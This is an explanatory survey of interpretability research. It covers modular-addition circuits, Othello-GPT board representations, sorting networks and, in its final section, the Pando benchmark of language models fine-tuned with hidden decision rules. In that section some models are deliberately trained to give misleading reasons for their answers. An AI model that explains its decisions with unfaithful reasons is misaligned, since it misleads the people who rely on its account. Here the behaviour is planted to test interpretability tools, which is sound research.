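The two measures from 2023 gave very different values for Model A and Model B, and a shared disc does not obviously explain why. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues address this in an appendix by recomputing both measures on many networks, using every triple of a, b and c instead of 100 random ones. The constant-attention and ordinary-attention networks overlapped on both measures.

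Their explanation is that the measures mainly detect whether units have unequal phases. The adding MLP is at the pizza end of both scales, and the side-by-side MLP is near the opposite end. Networks with ordinary attention are spread out in between, depending on how far their units' phases are from equal and how well their frequencies combine.

This works fairly well for distance irrelevance. On that measure, the two attention types are 0.21 apart, while their distances from the adding MLP are 0.71 and 0.75. On gradient symmetricity, however, the two types are 0.78 apart. The paper's table labels this a "very strong difference", but its text describes the two types as very close under all metrics. The table is more reliable, and by its figures much of the 2023 result still holds.

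One possible reason is that the disc describes activations on the 3,481 pairs that exist, whereas a gradient describes what happens when an embedding moves slightly from its position. With ordinary attention, this also changes the attention weights. Two networks can therefore have the same disc but different gradients.

The single-circle experiment from 2023 also distinguishes the two models. Accuracy had varied with a − b in Model A, but it did not when Zhong and colleagues ran the experiment on Model B. If Model B used only the midpoint, its accuracy should have dropped on nearly opposite pairs too.

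Another appendix by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggests how it might avoid that. In networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer units contain a second term that depends on a + b, in addition to the simple waves, so attention has already done a little of the multiplication that the clock requires. The replacement test suggests that networks can often get the right answers without this term, but Model A and Model B always gave the same answers. On this evidence, Model B seems to use the pizza procedure with some of the clock mixed in, and this mixture may affect its logits more than its accuracy.

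Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and not all other researchers have adopted the new view. In October 2026, Riemenschneider and Frank still called the clock the "canonical solution" for a standard transformer. They ablated the main frequencies in 100 networks, and each network lost at least 96 percentage points of accuracy. This confirms that the networks depend on circles, but networks that use the pizza procedure would fail in the same way.

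### From the midpoint to the answer

A network that represents the midpoint must still double its angle. Yip and colleagues explain this step as numerical integration, and they tested that explanation on 151 networks with constant attention. In 100 of these, each unit's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Across those 100, the approximation error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

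They also split the nonlinear function into two halves, max(x, 0) = |x|/2 + x/2. The pizza formula explains 99% of the variance in the logits that come from the |x| half alone, while the clock formula explains 85%. The x half carries the correction from the doubled frequencies, and this correction makes the full logits resemble a clock's. The same network therefore looks like a pizza or a clock depending on whether one fits the |x| half or the full logits.

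He and colleagues replaced the nonlinear function in a trained modulus-23 network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to chance, about 4%, with x or x³. The network needs only the function's even part, which has the same value at x and −x.

Squaring doubles the angle exactly, since the squared coordinates of a midpoint (r cos θ, r sin θ) differ by r² cos 2θ. Squaring also brings the pizza procedure closer to the clock procedure, because (cos wa + cos wb)² contains the product cos wa · cos wb, which the clock's identities require. The pizza procedure with squaring does multiply, but it does so in the MLP, after adding.

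With squares, He and colleagues could also calculate the result of the units' majority vote. They assume the network uses all 11 frequencies equally and the phases are balanced within each frequency. For 5 + 9, the right answer 14 scores 10.5 units, the false answers 10 and 18 (twice 5 and twice 9) score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The two false peaks come from the factor in a − b that also makes the pizza weak on opposite pairs. Unlike Model A, this network uses every frequency, probably because it has no trained embedding. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trained embedding or a second layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful.

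### How much detail counts

Most of these results are compatible. The researchers disagree mainly about the grain of description, which is how much detail counts when deciding whether two networks use the same mechanism. Model A and Model B match under some descriptions and differ under others.

| What has to match | Model A and Model B |
| --- | --- |
| The answer to every input | same |
| Several circles that together single out the sum | same |
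| The shape of the preactivations at one frequency | nearly the same, a disc |
| How the correct logit depends on a − b | different |
| The response to small changes in the embeddings | different |
| Whether attention weights depend on the input | different |

A choice of description can also make one procedure look like two. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, while those trained on modular addition use a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that this difference comes from how researchers ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are listed by exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle.

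Whether a testbed should count an interpretability method's report as correct depends on how finely mechanisms are described. Suppose a method examines Model B and reports that the network averages its two embeddings. The report is wrong according to the 2023 labels, but right, or nearly so, if judged by the shape of the preactivations. If the graders choose the level of detail after reading the report, they can score it either way. With a coarse enough description, all accurate networks share one mechanism, and mechanism-level ground truth adds nothing to task-level ground truth, while with a fine enough description no two trained networks share a mechanism.

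The builders of a testbed therefore have to state the grain before they score anyone, meaning which intermediate quantities an answer must name, on which inputs, and how close a match must be. Explaining 99% of the variance in the preactivations is a different standard from preserving every answer. Zhong and colleagues did part of this in 2023 when they defined the pizza by the pattern it leaves in the logits, whatever circuit produces that pattern. By their definition, finding a disc inside Model B does not make the model a pizza, because its correct logits lack the pizza's dependence on a − b.

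## Othello networks that track "mine" and "theirs"

In modular addition, researchers had to discover which intermediate quantities the networks compute. In a board game, the position after each move is an obvious candidate from the start, and anyone can work it out from the list of moves. Researchers can therefore check, square by square, whether a network that receives only the moves also represents the position.

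Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs flip. A player with no such move misses a turn. Because discs flip, the list of moves shows who first played on a square but not who owns it now.

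In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares is one token, and the network learns only to predict the next token. It never receives a board or any rules, and nothing in the input marks two squares as neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network on data with no games that open on C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

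These figures are for single predictions in games that the model did not generate. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sampled 1,000 whole games from Othello-GPT's own predictions, and 885 of them contained only legal moves.

### Reading the board by colour

Li and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they got on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7%. On the untrained network they were hardly better than linear probes, so their extra capacity alone does not explain their accuracy on the trained one.

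Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by editing its activations. They picked a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different disc, then let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's top N predictions should be exactly those moves. They counted as errors any illegal moves in the top N and any legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with editing and 2.68 without it.

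They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and averaged 0.06 errors with the edit, against 2.59 without it. An interchange intervention could not have tested these boards, because there is no source game to copy activations from.

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that its predictions depend on this representation. They wrote that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way", because they could not find it with linear probes.

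### The same board from the mover's side

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes on the same network to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, while linear probes for colour had stayed at about 75%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found nearly the same accuracies for both kinds of label.

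The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the older step-by-step method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors.

The two editing methods flipped discs about equally well, although one uses a nonlinear probe for colour and the other a single direction for ownership. The editing test is good evidence that the network uses its encoding of the board, but it would not have shown which description of that encoding was better.

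### Colour as a product

Multiplying by a sign that depends on whose turn it is converts one set of labels into the other. For any disc, let c be +1 if it is black and −1 if it is white, and let m be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then c = m · p.

| About to move | Disc | p | m | c = m · p |
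| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1, black |
| Black | theirs | +1 | −1 | −1, white |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1, white |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | +1, black |

Suppose a network stores m and p along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour can then only compute a weighted sum s = αm + βp + γ, and predict black when s is positive. The sum must be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the two middle rows. But the two values of s in each pair of rows add up to 2γ, which can't be both positive and negative, so no weights classify all four cases correctly. If the four cases are equally common, ordinary training drives α and β to zero, and the probe does no better than chance.

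This accounts for the 75%. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can detect it under either set of labels. On average over a game, about 47% of the squares are empty. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73%.

A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, because c = |m + p| − 1. As in the pizza procedure, two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. The nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found may therefore lie entirely in their probe. (A network could also compute the product and store it in a direction of its own, and then a linear colour probe would succeed. Othello-GPT apparently doesn't do this. It has little reason to, since the legal moves depend only on which discs are the mover's.)

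The two codes differ from the first move of a game. If Black opens at E3, the white disc on E4 flips to black. That disc was "theirs" before the move, because it was white with Black to play, and it is still "theirs" afterwards, because it is black with White to play. The disc on D5 stays white but changes from "theirs" to "mine". In the relative code, a disc's label changes each time the turn passes to the other player, unless the disc has just been flipped.

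If a researcher collects activations only when White is about to move, p is always −1 and c = −m, so colour is perfectly readable with a weighted sum. The same is true if Black is always about to move. Whether colour looks "linearly represented" can therefore depend on which positions the researcher sampled. A colour probe trained only on Black's turns would name the wrong colour for every disc on White's turns.

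Even the relative labels can be wrong. Nanda and colleagues determined whose turn it was by whether the move number was odd or even. But the list of moves doesn't record missed turns, so after one, this rule gives the wrong player. Cao and colleagues avoid this by replaying every game on a simulated board.

Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing what to probe for. Black and white are the natural labels for someone watching a game, but Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn. The researchers had exact ground truth for the contents of every square but not for how the network encodes them, and a reasonable choice of labels led them to describe the encoding incorrectly.

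### How far a probe gets without the flips

Accuracies such as 75% are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the board simpler methods can predict. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reran the probes on Othello-GPT and compared their accuracies with "floors". These are the accuracies that standard classifiers achieve from simplified descriptions of the moves, without using the network or simulating any flips.

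The lowest floor uses only the square's position and the move number. The next adds whether either player played on the square in the last four moves and how far the square is from the latest move. The highest adds which player placed each disc and how long ago, in effect the board as it would look if discs never flipped.

| | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor: position and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
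| Floor: recent moves added | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor: who placed each disc added | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.985 |

The full list of moves determines the board, so the highest possible score is 1. Garg reports how much of the gap between the floor and 1 a probe covers, calculated as (score − floor)/(1 − floor). Measured from the highest floor, the linear probe for mine and theirs covers 92% of the gap. That part of its accuracy must come from information about flips, so the 92% figure is much stronger evidence for a board representation than the raw score alone.

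The linear probe for colour scores −0.30 because it does worse than a record of who placed each disc. The same network's activations yield 92% when the labels are "mine" and "theirs", so the colour score alone would wrongly suggest that the activations contain no information about flips. A floor such as the record of who placed each disc helps to interpret a score, but it can't correct for labels that the network doesn't use.

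The accuracy of Garg's nonlinear colour probe is also well below the 98% that Li and colleagues achieved. Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original probes used, and treats these accuracies as lower bounds. The smaller sample hardly reduced the accuracy of the linear probe for mine and theirs, perhaps because that probe had no multiplication to learn.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders on the board

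Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that these features match meaningful concepts, but for an ordinary language model they have no list of the right concepts to check the features against.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games to supply such a list. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a similar network for chess, then scored them on coverage and board reconstruction. Both scores use F1, which combines precision (how often a fact about the board is true when a feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the fact is true). For coverage,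 they found the single feature that best predicted each fact, such as "there is a knight on F3", and averaged the F1 values. For board reconstruction, they used only features with at least 95% precision for some fact and measured how well these together recovered the whole position.

| | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
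| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The autoencoders' features together recover most of the board, but few of them represent the contents of a single square. The linear probes show that the network has directions for single squares, so the autoencoders are missing some of these directions.

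Karvonen and colleagues label Othello discs and chess pieces as black or white. The evidence from Othello-GPT suggests these are the wrong labels, and the researchers noticed that their own features usually tracked the player to move. They therefore took activations only from the point just before White moves. White is then always the player to move, so "white" and "mine" are the same label and the scores are meaningful.

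Without that restriction, a perfect autoencoder could have failed the test, and an error in the labels would have looked like a fault in the autoencoder. Suppose an autoencoder had flawless "mine" and "theirs" features for every square, but was scored against colour on both players' turns. When the "mine" feature for a square was active, the disc would be black about half the time, and the feature would be active for only about half of the black discs on that square. Its F1 for "black" would therefore be about 0.5. Board reconstruction would be zero, because no feature would come near 95% precision.

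Even with suitable labels, a testbed may not be able to rank methods. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a nested design and reports that the two board-game scores did not clearly separate it from four other designs. Cao and colleagues scored eight designs using labels relative to the player and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. They matched the designs at roughly 180 to 260 active features per activation, while the designs in the Matryoshka comparison scored best, and about the same, at 150 or fewer. The ranking may therefore depend on how many features researchers allow to be active.

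Researchers also choose which board facts to look for. In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for one outside the usual list, whether a disc is "stable", meaning that no later move can flip it. They found autoencoder features that predict stability, mostly in layers 2 to 4. The features varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may only be responding to edges and corners. They could label the stable discs because the board is known, but they can't determine from the board whether the network has a variable for stability.

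### From the board to the next move

Probes can read the board from a network's activations even when the network does not use that information to predict moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with as few as one layer. The smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones. But when the researchers edited the board encoded in a one-layer network, its predictions did not change to match. In the eight-layer network, edits worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two, where the probes were close to their highest accuracy.

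Even the full network does not always seem to derive legal moves from the board state. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probes get all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions are all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions sometimes become legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes get every square right, and this becomes more common towards the end. The network could be using a simpler shortcut, since late in the game most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the network's representation of the board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting legal moves.

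The network has eight layers, too few to update the board after each move, as a person would, in a game of up to 60 moves. Parts of the method it uses instead are fairly clear. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and the first attention layer gathers this from the earlier moves. After that layer, a linear probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention heads attend only to the mover's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "theirs" encoding. The network also has a direction for "this disc has just flipped", and subtracting it changes the predicted moves.

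The flips seem to depend on many narrow rules, as Jennifer Lin and colleagues proposed in a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the post's examples, a unit in an early MLP layer. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the unit pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is only sometimes right, because it also matters who owned those discs and whether another disc closes the line. The unit is still a useful heuristic, and other units can presumably correct its errors.

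Singh and colleagues searched for rules like this automatically. For each MLP unit, they fitted a decision tree to predict its activation from the board, the last move and the latest flips, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 units. Many of these units respond to a particular line of discs that makes a move legal. Replacing them with their trees' outputs kept the network's predictions accurate, while replacing them with their average activations made the predictions much less accurate.

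Singh and colleagues also ran a finer test of whether the units do the specific job their trees describe. For each square, they ablated the units for one line that makes the move legal, then compared positions where that line applies (the targeted cases) with positions where a different line does (the control cases). Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the control cases. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the units are specialised. But in more than nine out of ten targeted cases, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

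These rules differ greatly from the textbook algorithm, which checks each direction for a trapped line and flips it, but a list of correct boards is consistent with either. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) supports this by changing the rules of the game. In one variant only the outermost two trapped discs flip, and in another the trapped discs disappear. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty work on networks trained on any of these games. In a network trained on two games at once, editing the other game's board with probe directions learned from ordinary Othello worked almost as well as using that game's own directions. The same encoding of the board can therefore work with different update rules, so finding it does not reveal which rule the network applies.

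Agreement between networks doesn't settle the question either, because networks can represent the same board and still compute it differently. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the same games. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then learned linear maps from one model's activations to another's and found that the board features matched closely. This match is evidence that the models hold similar information, and Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

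The training games also matter. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on human championship games. When two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, that network may accept a move after one sequence and reject it after the other. This could not happen if its moves depended only on the current board.

The known board is enough to check a claim such as "this direction means that E4 is the opponent's", provided that the labels are relative to the player, but not a claim about how the network computes this. Singh and colleagues offer their catalogue of rule-based units as a reference for testing other methods, which would partly fill this gap. But nobody built those rules into the network, and the trees are fitted descriptions that leave up to 30% of a unit's variance unexplained. When another method disagrees with a tree,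 the tree may be wrong.

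## Sorting networks that differ only on longer lists

Researchers can run a modular-addition network on every possible input, but most tasks have far too many inputs for that. Two networks may then agree on every input anyone has checked and still give different answers on others.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, usually drawn at random from 1 to 256. The network reads the list and a separator token, then outputs the numbers one at a time, smallest first. If the list were 40, 7, 93 and 12, it would have to output 7 after the separator, 12 after 7, and so on. At each step it must find the next number up from the current one. The difference between these two numbers is called the gap, so the gap between 7 and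 12 is 5.

The networks have two layers, with one attention head in each, and receive no information about position. A single attention layer can in principle do the task, so the second is spare capacity. The networks were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They all learned to sort random lists of length 16 perfectly.

### Removing the second attention layer

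Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted every list, others sorted almost none, and hardly any fell in between. Removing the first attention layer instead ruined every network. Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that still sort without the second attention layer single-stage and the others two-stage.

In a single-stage network, the current number attends most strongly to the next number up, and less strongly to a few larger ones. On lists of 16, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of the attention, and Gatmiry and colleagues call these the candidate set. Sometimes the wrong number gets the most attention but the network still gives the right answer, so a later step must correct the error. They suggest that the MLPs and the final matrix choose among the candidates, but did not test this.

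Work on other sorting networks gives some support for a selection step. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026) translate trained transformers into short programs in a version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. They accept a program only if it matches the network's output on at least 90% of inputs. In their program for a one-layer sorting network, attention gives more weight to numbers slightly above the current one, and the MLP then keeps only the number with the most attention. This selection step is simpler than what a single-stage network must do when its strongest candidate is wrong.

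### How two layers share the work

The evidence is better for two-stage networks. Gatmiry and colleagues argue that the first attention layer handles small gaps and the second handles larger ones. As the gap grows, the first layer attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers already written, none of which can be the answer. Without the second attention layer, most two-stage networks can no longer sort whole lists, but they still find the next number every time when the gap is 1. A minority fail even when the gap is 1.

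In a more direct test, Gatmiry and colleagues forced one layer's attention onto a chosen number and measured how often the network then output that number. They tested 23 two-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 512. When they forced the first layer, they changed only its direct effect on the output and left the second layer's input unchanged. Forcing the second layer worked nearly every time at every gap. Forcing the first layer worked in some networks at a gap of 1, but almost never at a gap of 20.

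At medium gaps, the layers also seem to cooperate. The second layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first layer. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer gives the second an upper bound. For example, if the current number is 250 and the first layer attends to 280, the second layer only has to search between 250 and 280.

To test this, they fixed the current number at 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer's favourite usually lay between 250 and the forced number, and it rose as the forced number rose, levelling off at about 300. The first layer's MLP carries the hint. When the second attention layer received only that MLP's output, accuracy on whole lists fell by at most 0.05 percentage points in 13 networks. (Two others did not fit the pattern.)

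The first layer can therefore shift where the second one searches. Gatmiry and colleagues only hypothesise that this explains the second layer's high accuracy and helps with longer lists. The pattern does not hold when the forced number is very close to the current one, as it usually is on very long lists, so the hint probably matters most at intermediate lengths.

### Longer lists and consecutive numbers

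When Gatmiry and colleagues tested the networks on lists of up to 256 numbers, the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect, but the single-stage networks did not.

Longer lists are more crowded. If a list contains K of the numbers from 1 to N, on average, a fraction K/N of its gaps equal 1. For N = 256, that is 6% of the gaps at length 16, half at length 128 and all at length 256. Crowding also enlarges the candidate sets. At length 128, the first layer of a single-stage network spreads its attention over about 8.7 numbers, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network.

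The single-stage networks also fail on short lists when the gaps between numbers are small. They cannot sort 16 consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116 in shuffled order, while the two-stage networks can. Random testing would almost certainly miss this, because only 241 of the roughly 10²⁵ ways to choose 16 numbers from 256 are consecutive. Training used about 250 million lists, so the chance that any of them contained only consecutive numbers is less than one in a hundred trillion.

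The failure depends on the training lists as well as on the mechanism. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the steps right on a fully consecutive list, and those trained on lists of 64 got 100%. But training on longer lists makes large gaps rarer, which causes a different failure. Every network, of either type, handles gaps up to a certain size and fails abruptly above it, so even one that can put all 256 numbers in order does not sort every possible list. This limit is lower for networks trained on longer lists, though two-stage networks usually have a higher limit than single-stage ones with the same training.

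### Choosing the outcome

Testbed builders can choose which type of network they get by adjusting the starting weights, without changing the training data. In one experiment with numbers from 1 to 128, Gatmiry and colleagues started both layers at a scale of 0.01, and 26% of 100 networks became two-stage. When they raised the second layer's scale to 0.013, all of the networks became two-stage. When they instead raised the first layer's scale to 0.012, none did. They suggest that the layer with larger starting weights learns first and may solve the task before the other contributes.

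However, the labels describe which layers a network needs, which does not determine how it behaves. In one comparison, all the networks with two attention heads in each layer were single-stage, and all could sort long lists. One-layer networks with two heads could also sort long lists, but failed if either head was removed. In these experiments, sorting long lists apparently depended on having two working heads, whether in one layer or in two.

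Even that does not always hold. Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer, one-head networks on lists of up to 50 numbers from 1 to 150, and all ten sorted lists of 101 to 150 numbers. Their training differed in several ways, but a likely reason is that their longest training lists were crowded, with about a third of the gaps equal to 1. That would fit the success of the single-stage networks trained on lists of 64.

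### The opposite result for finding a minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to output only the smallest number in a list, and the lists could now contain duplicates. Removing the second attention layer again distinguished single-stage from two-stage networks, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

Two-stage networks do badly when many numbers are close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists and common in long ones. Single-stage networks do better in that case but worse when the list contains duplicates.

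Duplicates may be difficult because of how attention works. The attention a number receives is proportional to e raised to its score. If the minimum has score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

e^a₁ > n · e^a₂, or equivalently a₁ − a₂ > ln n.

With ten copies, the difference in scores must exceed 2.3. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a second layer helps make such distinctions, but they have not tested this.

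The third task was giving change. The network receives a set of coin values and a target, and must repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 and a target of 40, it should output the remainders 15, 5 and 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better on larger inputs, in this case larger sets of coins. But the link was weaker than in sorting, and many networks fell between the two types.

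Knowing that a network needs its second attention layer is therefore not enough to predict how it will handle longer lists. The prediction also requires knowing which inputs its mechanism handles badly and whether those inputs become more common as lists get longer.

### Mistakes as evidence of a mechanism

An ablation had separated the sorting networks before they were tested on longer lists. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that errors on longer inputs can also help identify a mechanism. They trained language models to track three or five objects through a series of reshuffles and give the order after each one.

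Each model learned one of two procedures. In the associative one, each layer combines neighbouring groups of reshuffles, so the groups double in length with each layer. In the parity-associative one, the model first computes whether the reshuffles amount to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then uses the associative procedure to find the correct order among those that remain.

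Both kinds of model are accurate up to about the length of the training sequences, and then their accuracy drops sharply. Beyond that point, a parity-associative model often gets the order wrong but its parity (odd or even) right, while an associative model starts getting both wrong at the same length. Li, Guo and Andreas found this difference reliable enough to classify models by their errors after only 10,000 training steps. Probes and activation swaps support the same division, although the researchers warn that finding an algorithm's expected signs is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it.

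As with sorting, the procedure a model learns depends partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data can change it. Researchers can also influence which procedure the model learns by training it to predict odd or even before the full task, which consistently produced the parity-associative procedure.

### Testing more inputs instead

Running the one-head sorting networks on longer random lists would have separated the two types without anyone looking inside them. Wide enough tests might therefore seem able to replace knowledge of the mechanism.

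Testing every possible list soon becomes impossible as lists get longer. Knowing a network's mechanism can replace the exhaustive test, but the guarantee is weaker. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to output the largest of several numbers from 0 to 63. Each extra number multiplies the possible inputs by 64, and the longest lists they could test exhaustively had four numbers, which give about 17 million inputs. The networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Using part of this knowledge, Gross and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than checking every case. The proof guaranteed only about 95% accuracy, on average, for networks that were actually 99.9% accurate.

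Testing a random sample takes less computation, but researchers have to choose a distribution to sample from. Longer lists reveal failures on small gaps but make failures on large gaps harder to find, because large gaps become rarer. Gatmiry and colleagues exposed both kinds of failure by building lists with specific gaps. Knowing how a network works helps researchers choose such inputs.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed that even partial knowledge can help. They trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could learn to check either the counts or the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy. On new strings such as ")(", where the two rules disagree, some networks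 followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A third group used only the first bracket, a rule that would have failed on the training data.

Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones, so the researchers could predict behaviour on new inputs from activations on old ones. But when they ablated attention in networks with one common kind of these heads, the networks followed the rule more often, so the heads were interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted it.

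The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. An ablation result, like an accuracy measurement, applies to the inputs researchers tested.

Tests on a wider range of inputs also miss some differences in mechanism. A two-stage network with one head per layer and a one-layer network with two heads can both sort long lists, but only the first passes information from one attention layer to another. If two networks give the same answer to every possible input, as the clock and pizza networks do at modulus 59, no test of their answers can distinguish them.

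## Language models trained on a hidden decision rule

Someone who only wants to predict a network's decisions may not care which procedure produces them. *Pando*, the benchmark of planted decision trees mentioned earlier, measures how much each interpretability tool helps with this kind of prediction. For the benchmark, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained 720 language models to follow known rules.

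### Rules for buying a car

Every model is a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. In one of three scenarios, the model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to whether it should buy the car. The description has ten fields. Five have two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition), and five are whole numbers (year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price).

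The rule is a random decision tree with a depth of 1 to 4, where depth is the number of checks before an answer. A tree of depth 2 might check whether the car is used, and then whether its price is within a limit. If the limit is $60,000 for used cars and $45,000 for new ones, the answer for a $50,000 car is yes if it is used and no if it is new.

The researchers planted the rules by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples. They trained each model on 100,000 examples written in about 1,000 wordings and tested it on a wording that never appeared in training. They kept a model only if it followed its rule more than 95% of the time.

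The training also controlled how the models explain their answers. A third of the models learned to add a faithful reason to each answer, such as "yes, because the car is used". Another third learned to give a misleading reason, based on a second decision tree that uses none of the fields in the true one. The rest learned to answer only yes or no.

To test a tool, the researchers give an agent the fine-tuned model's decisions on ten cars, along with the tool's output for those cars. The agent is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 writes a rule that fits the evidence, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other cars. The agent's accuracy is the share of those 90 cars on which its decision matches the fine-tuned model's.

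### When asking would have been enough

Suppose an agent uses a tool to work out that a model buys only used cars. The tool looks useful, but asking the model directly might have revealed the same rule. The researchers call this the elicitation confounder. To detect it, they compare each tool with black-box baselines, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

They also prove a bound that makes the idea precise. Let D be the ten labelled examples, V any explanation the model gives when asked, W the tool's output, X a new car and Y the model's decision on it. Acc\*(D, V) is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve from D, V and X, and Acc\*(D, V, W) is the best accuracy with W as well. Then

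0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount of information W adds about Y once D, V and X are known. If it is zero, the tool can't improve on the best black-box prediction.

The proof uses an ideal predictor, which always picks the likelier decision. Its accuracy is therefore ½ plus the average distance between its probability of a yes and ½. The tool's output can shift that probability, and accuracy rises by at most the average size of the shift. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the average shift to the square root of half the information.

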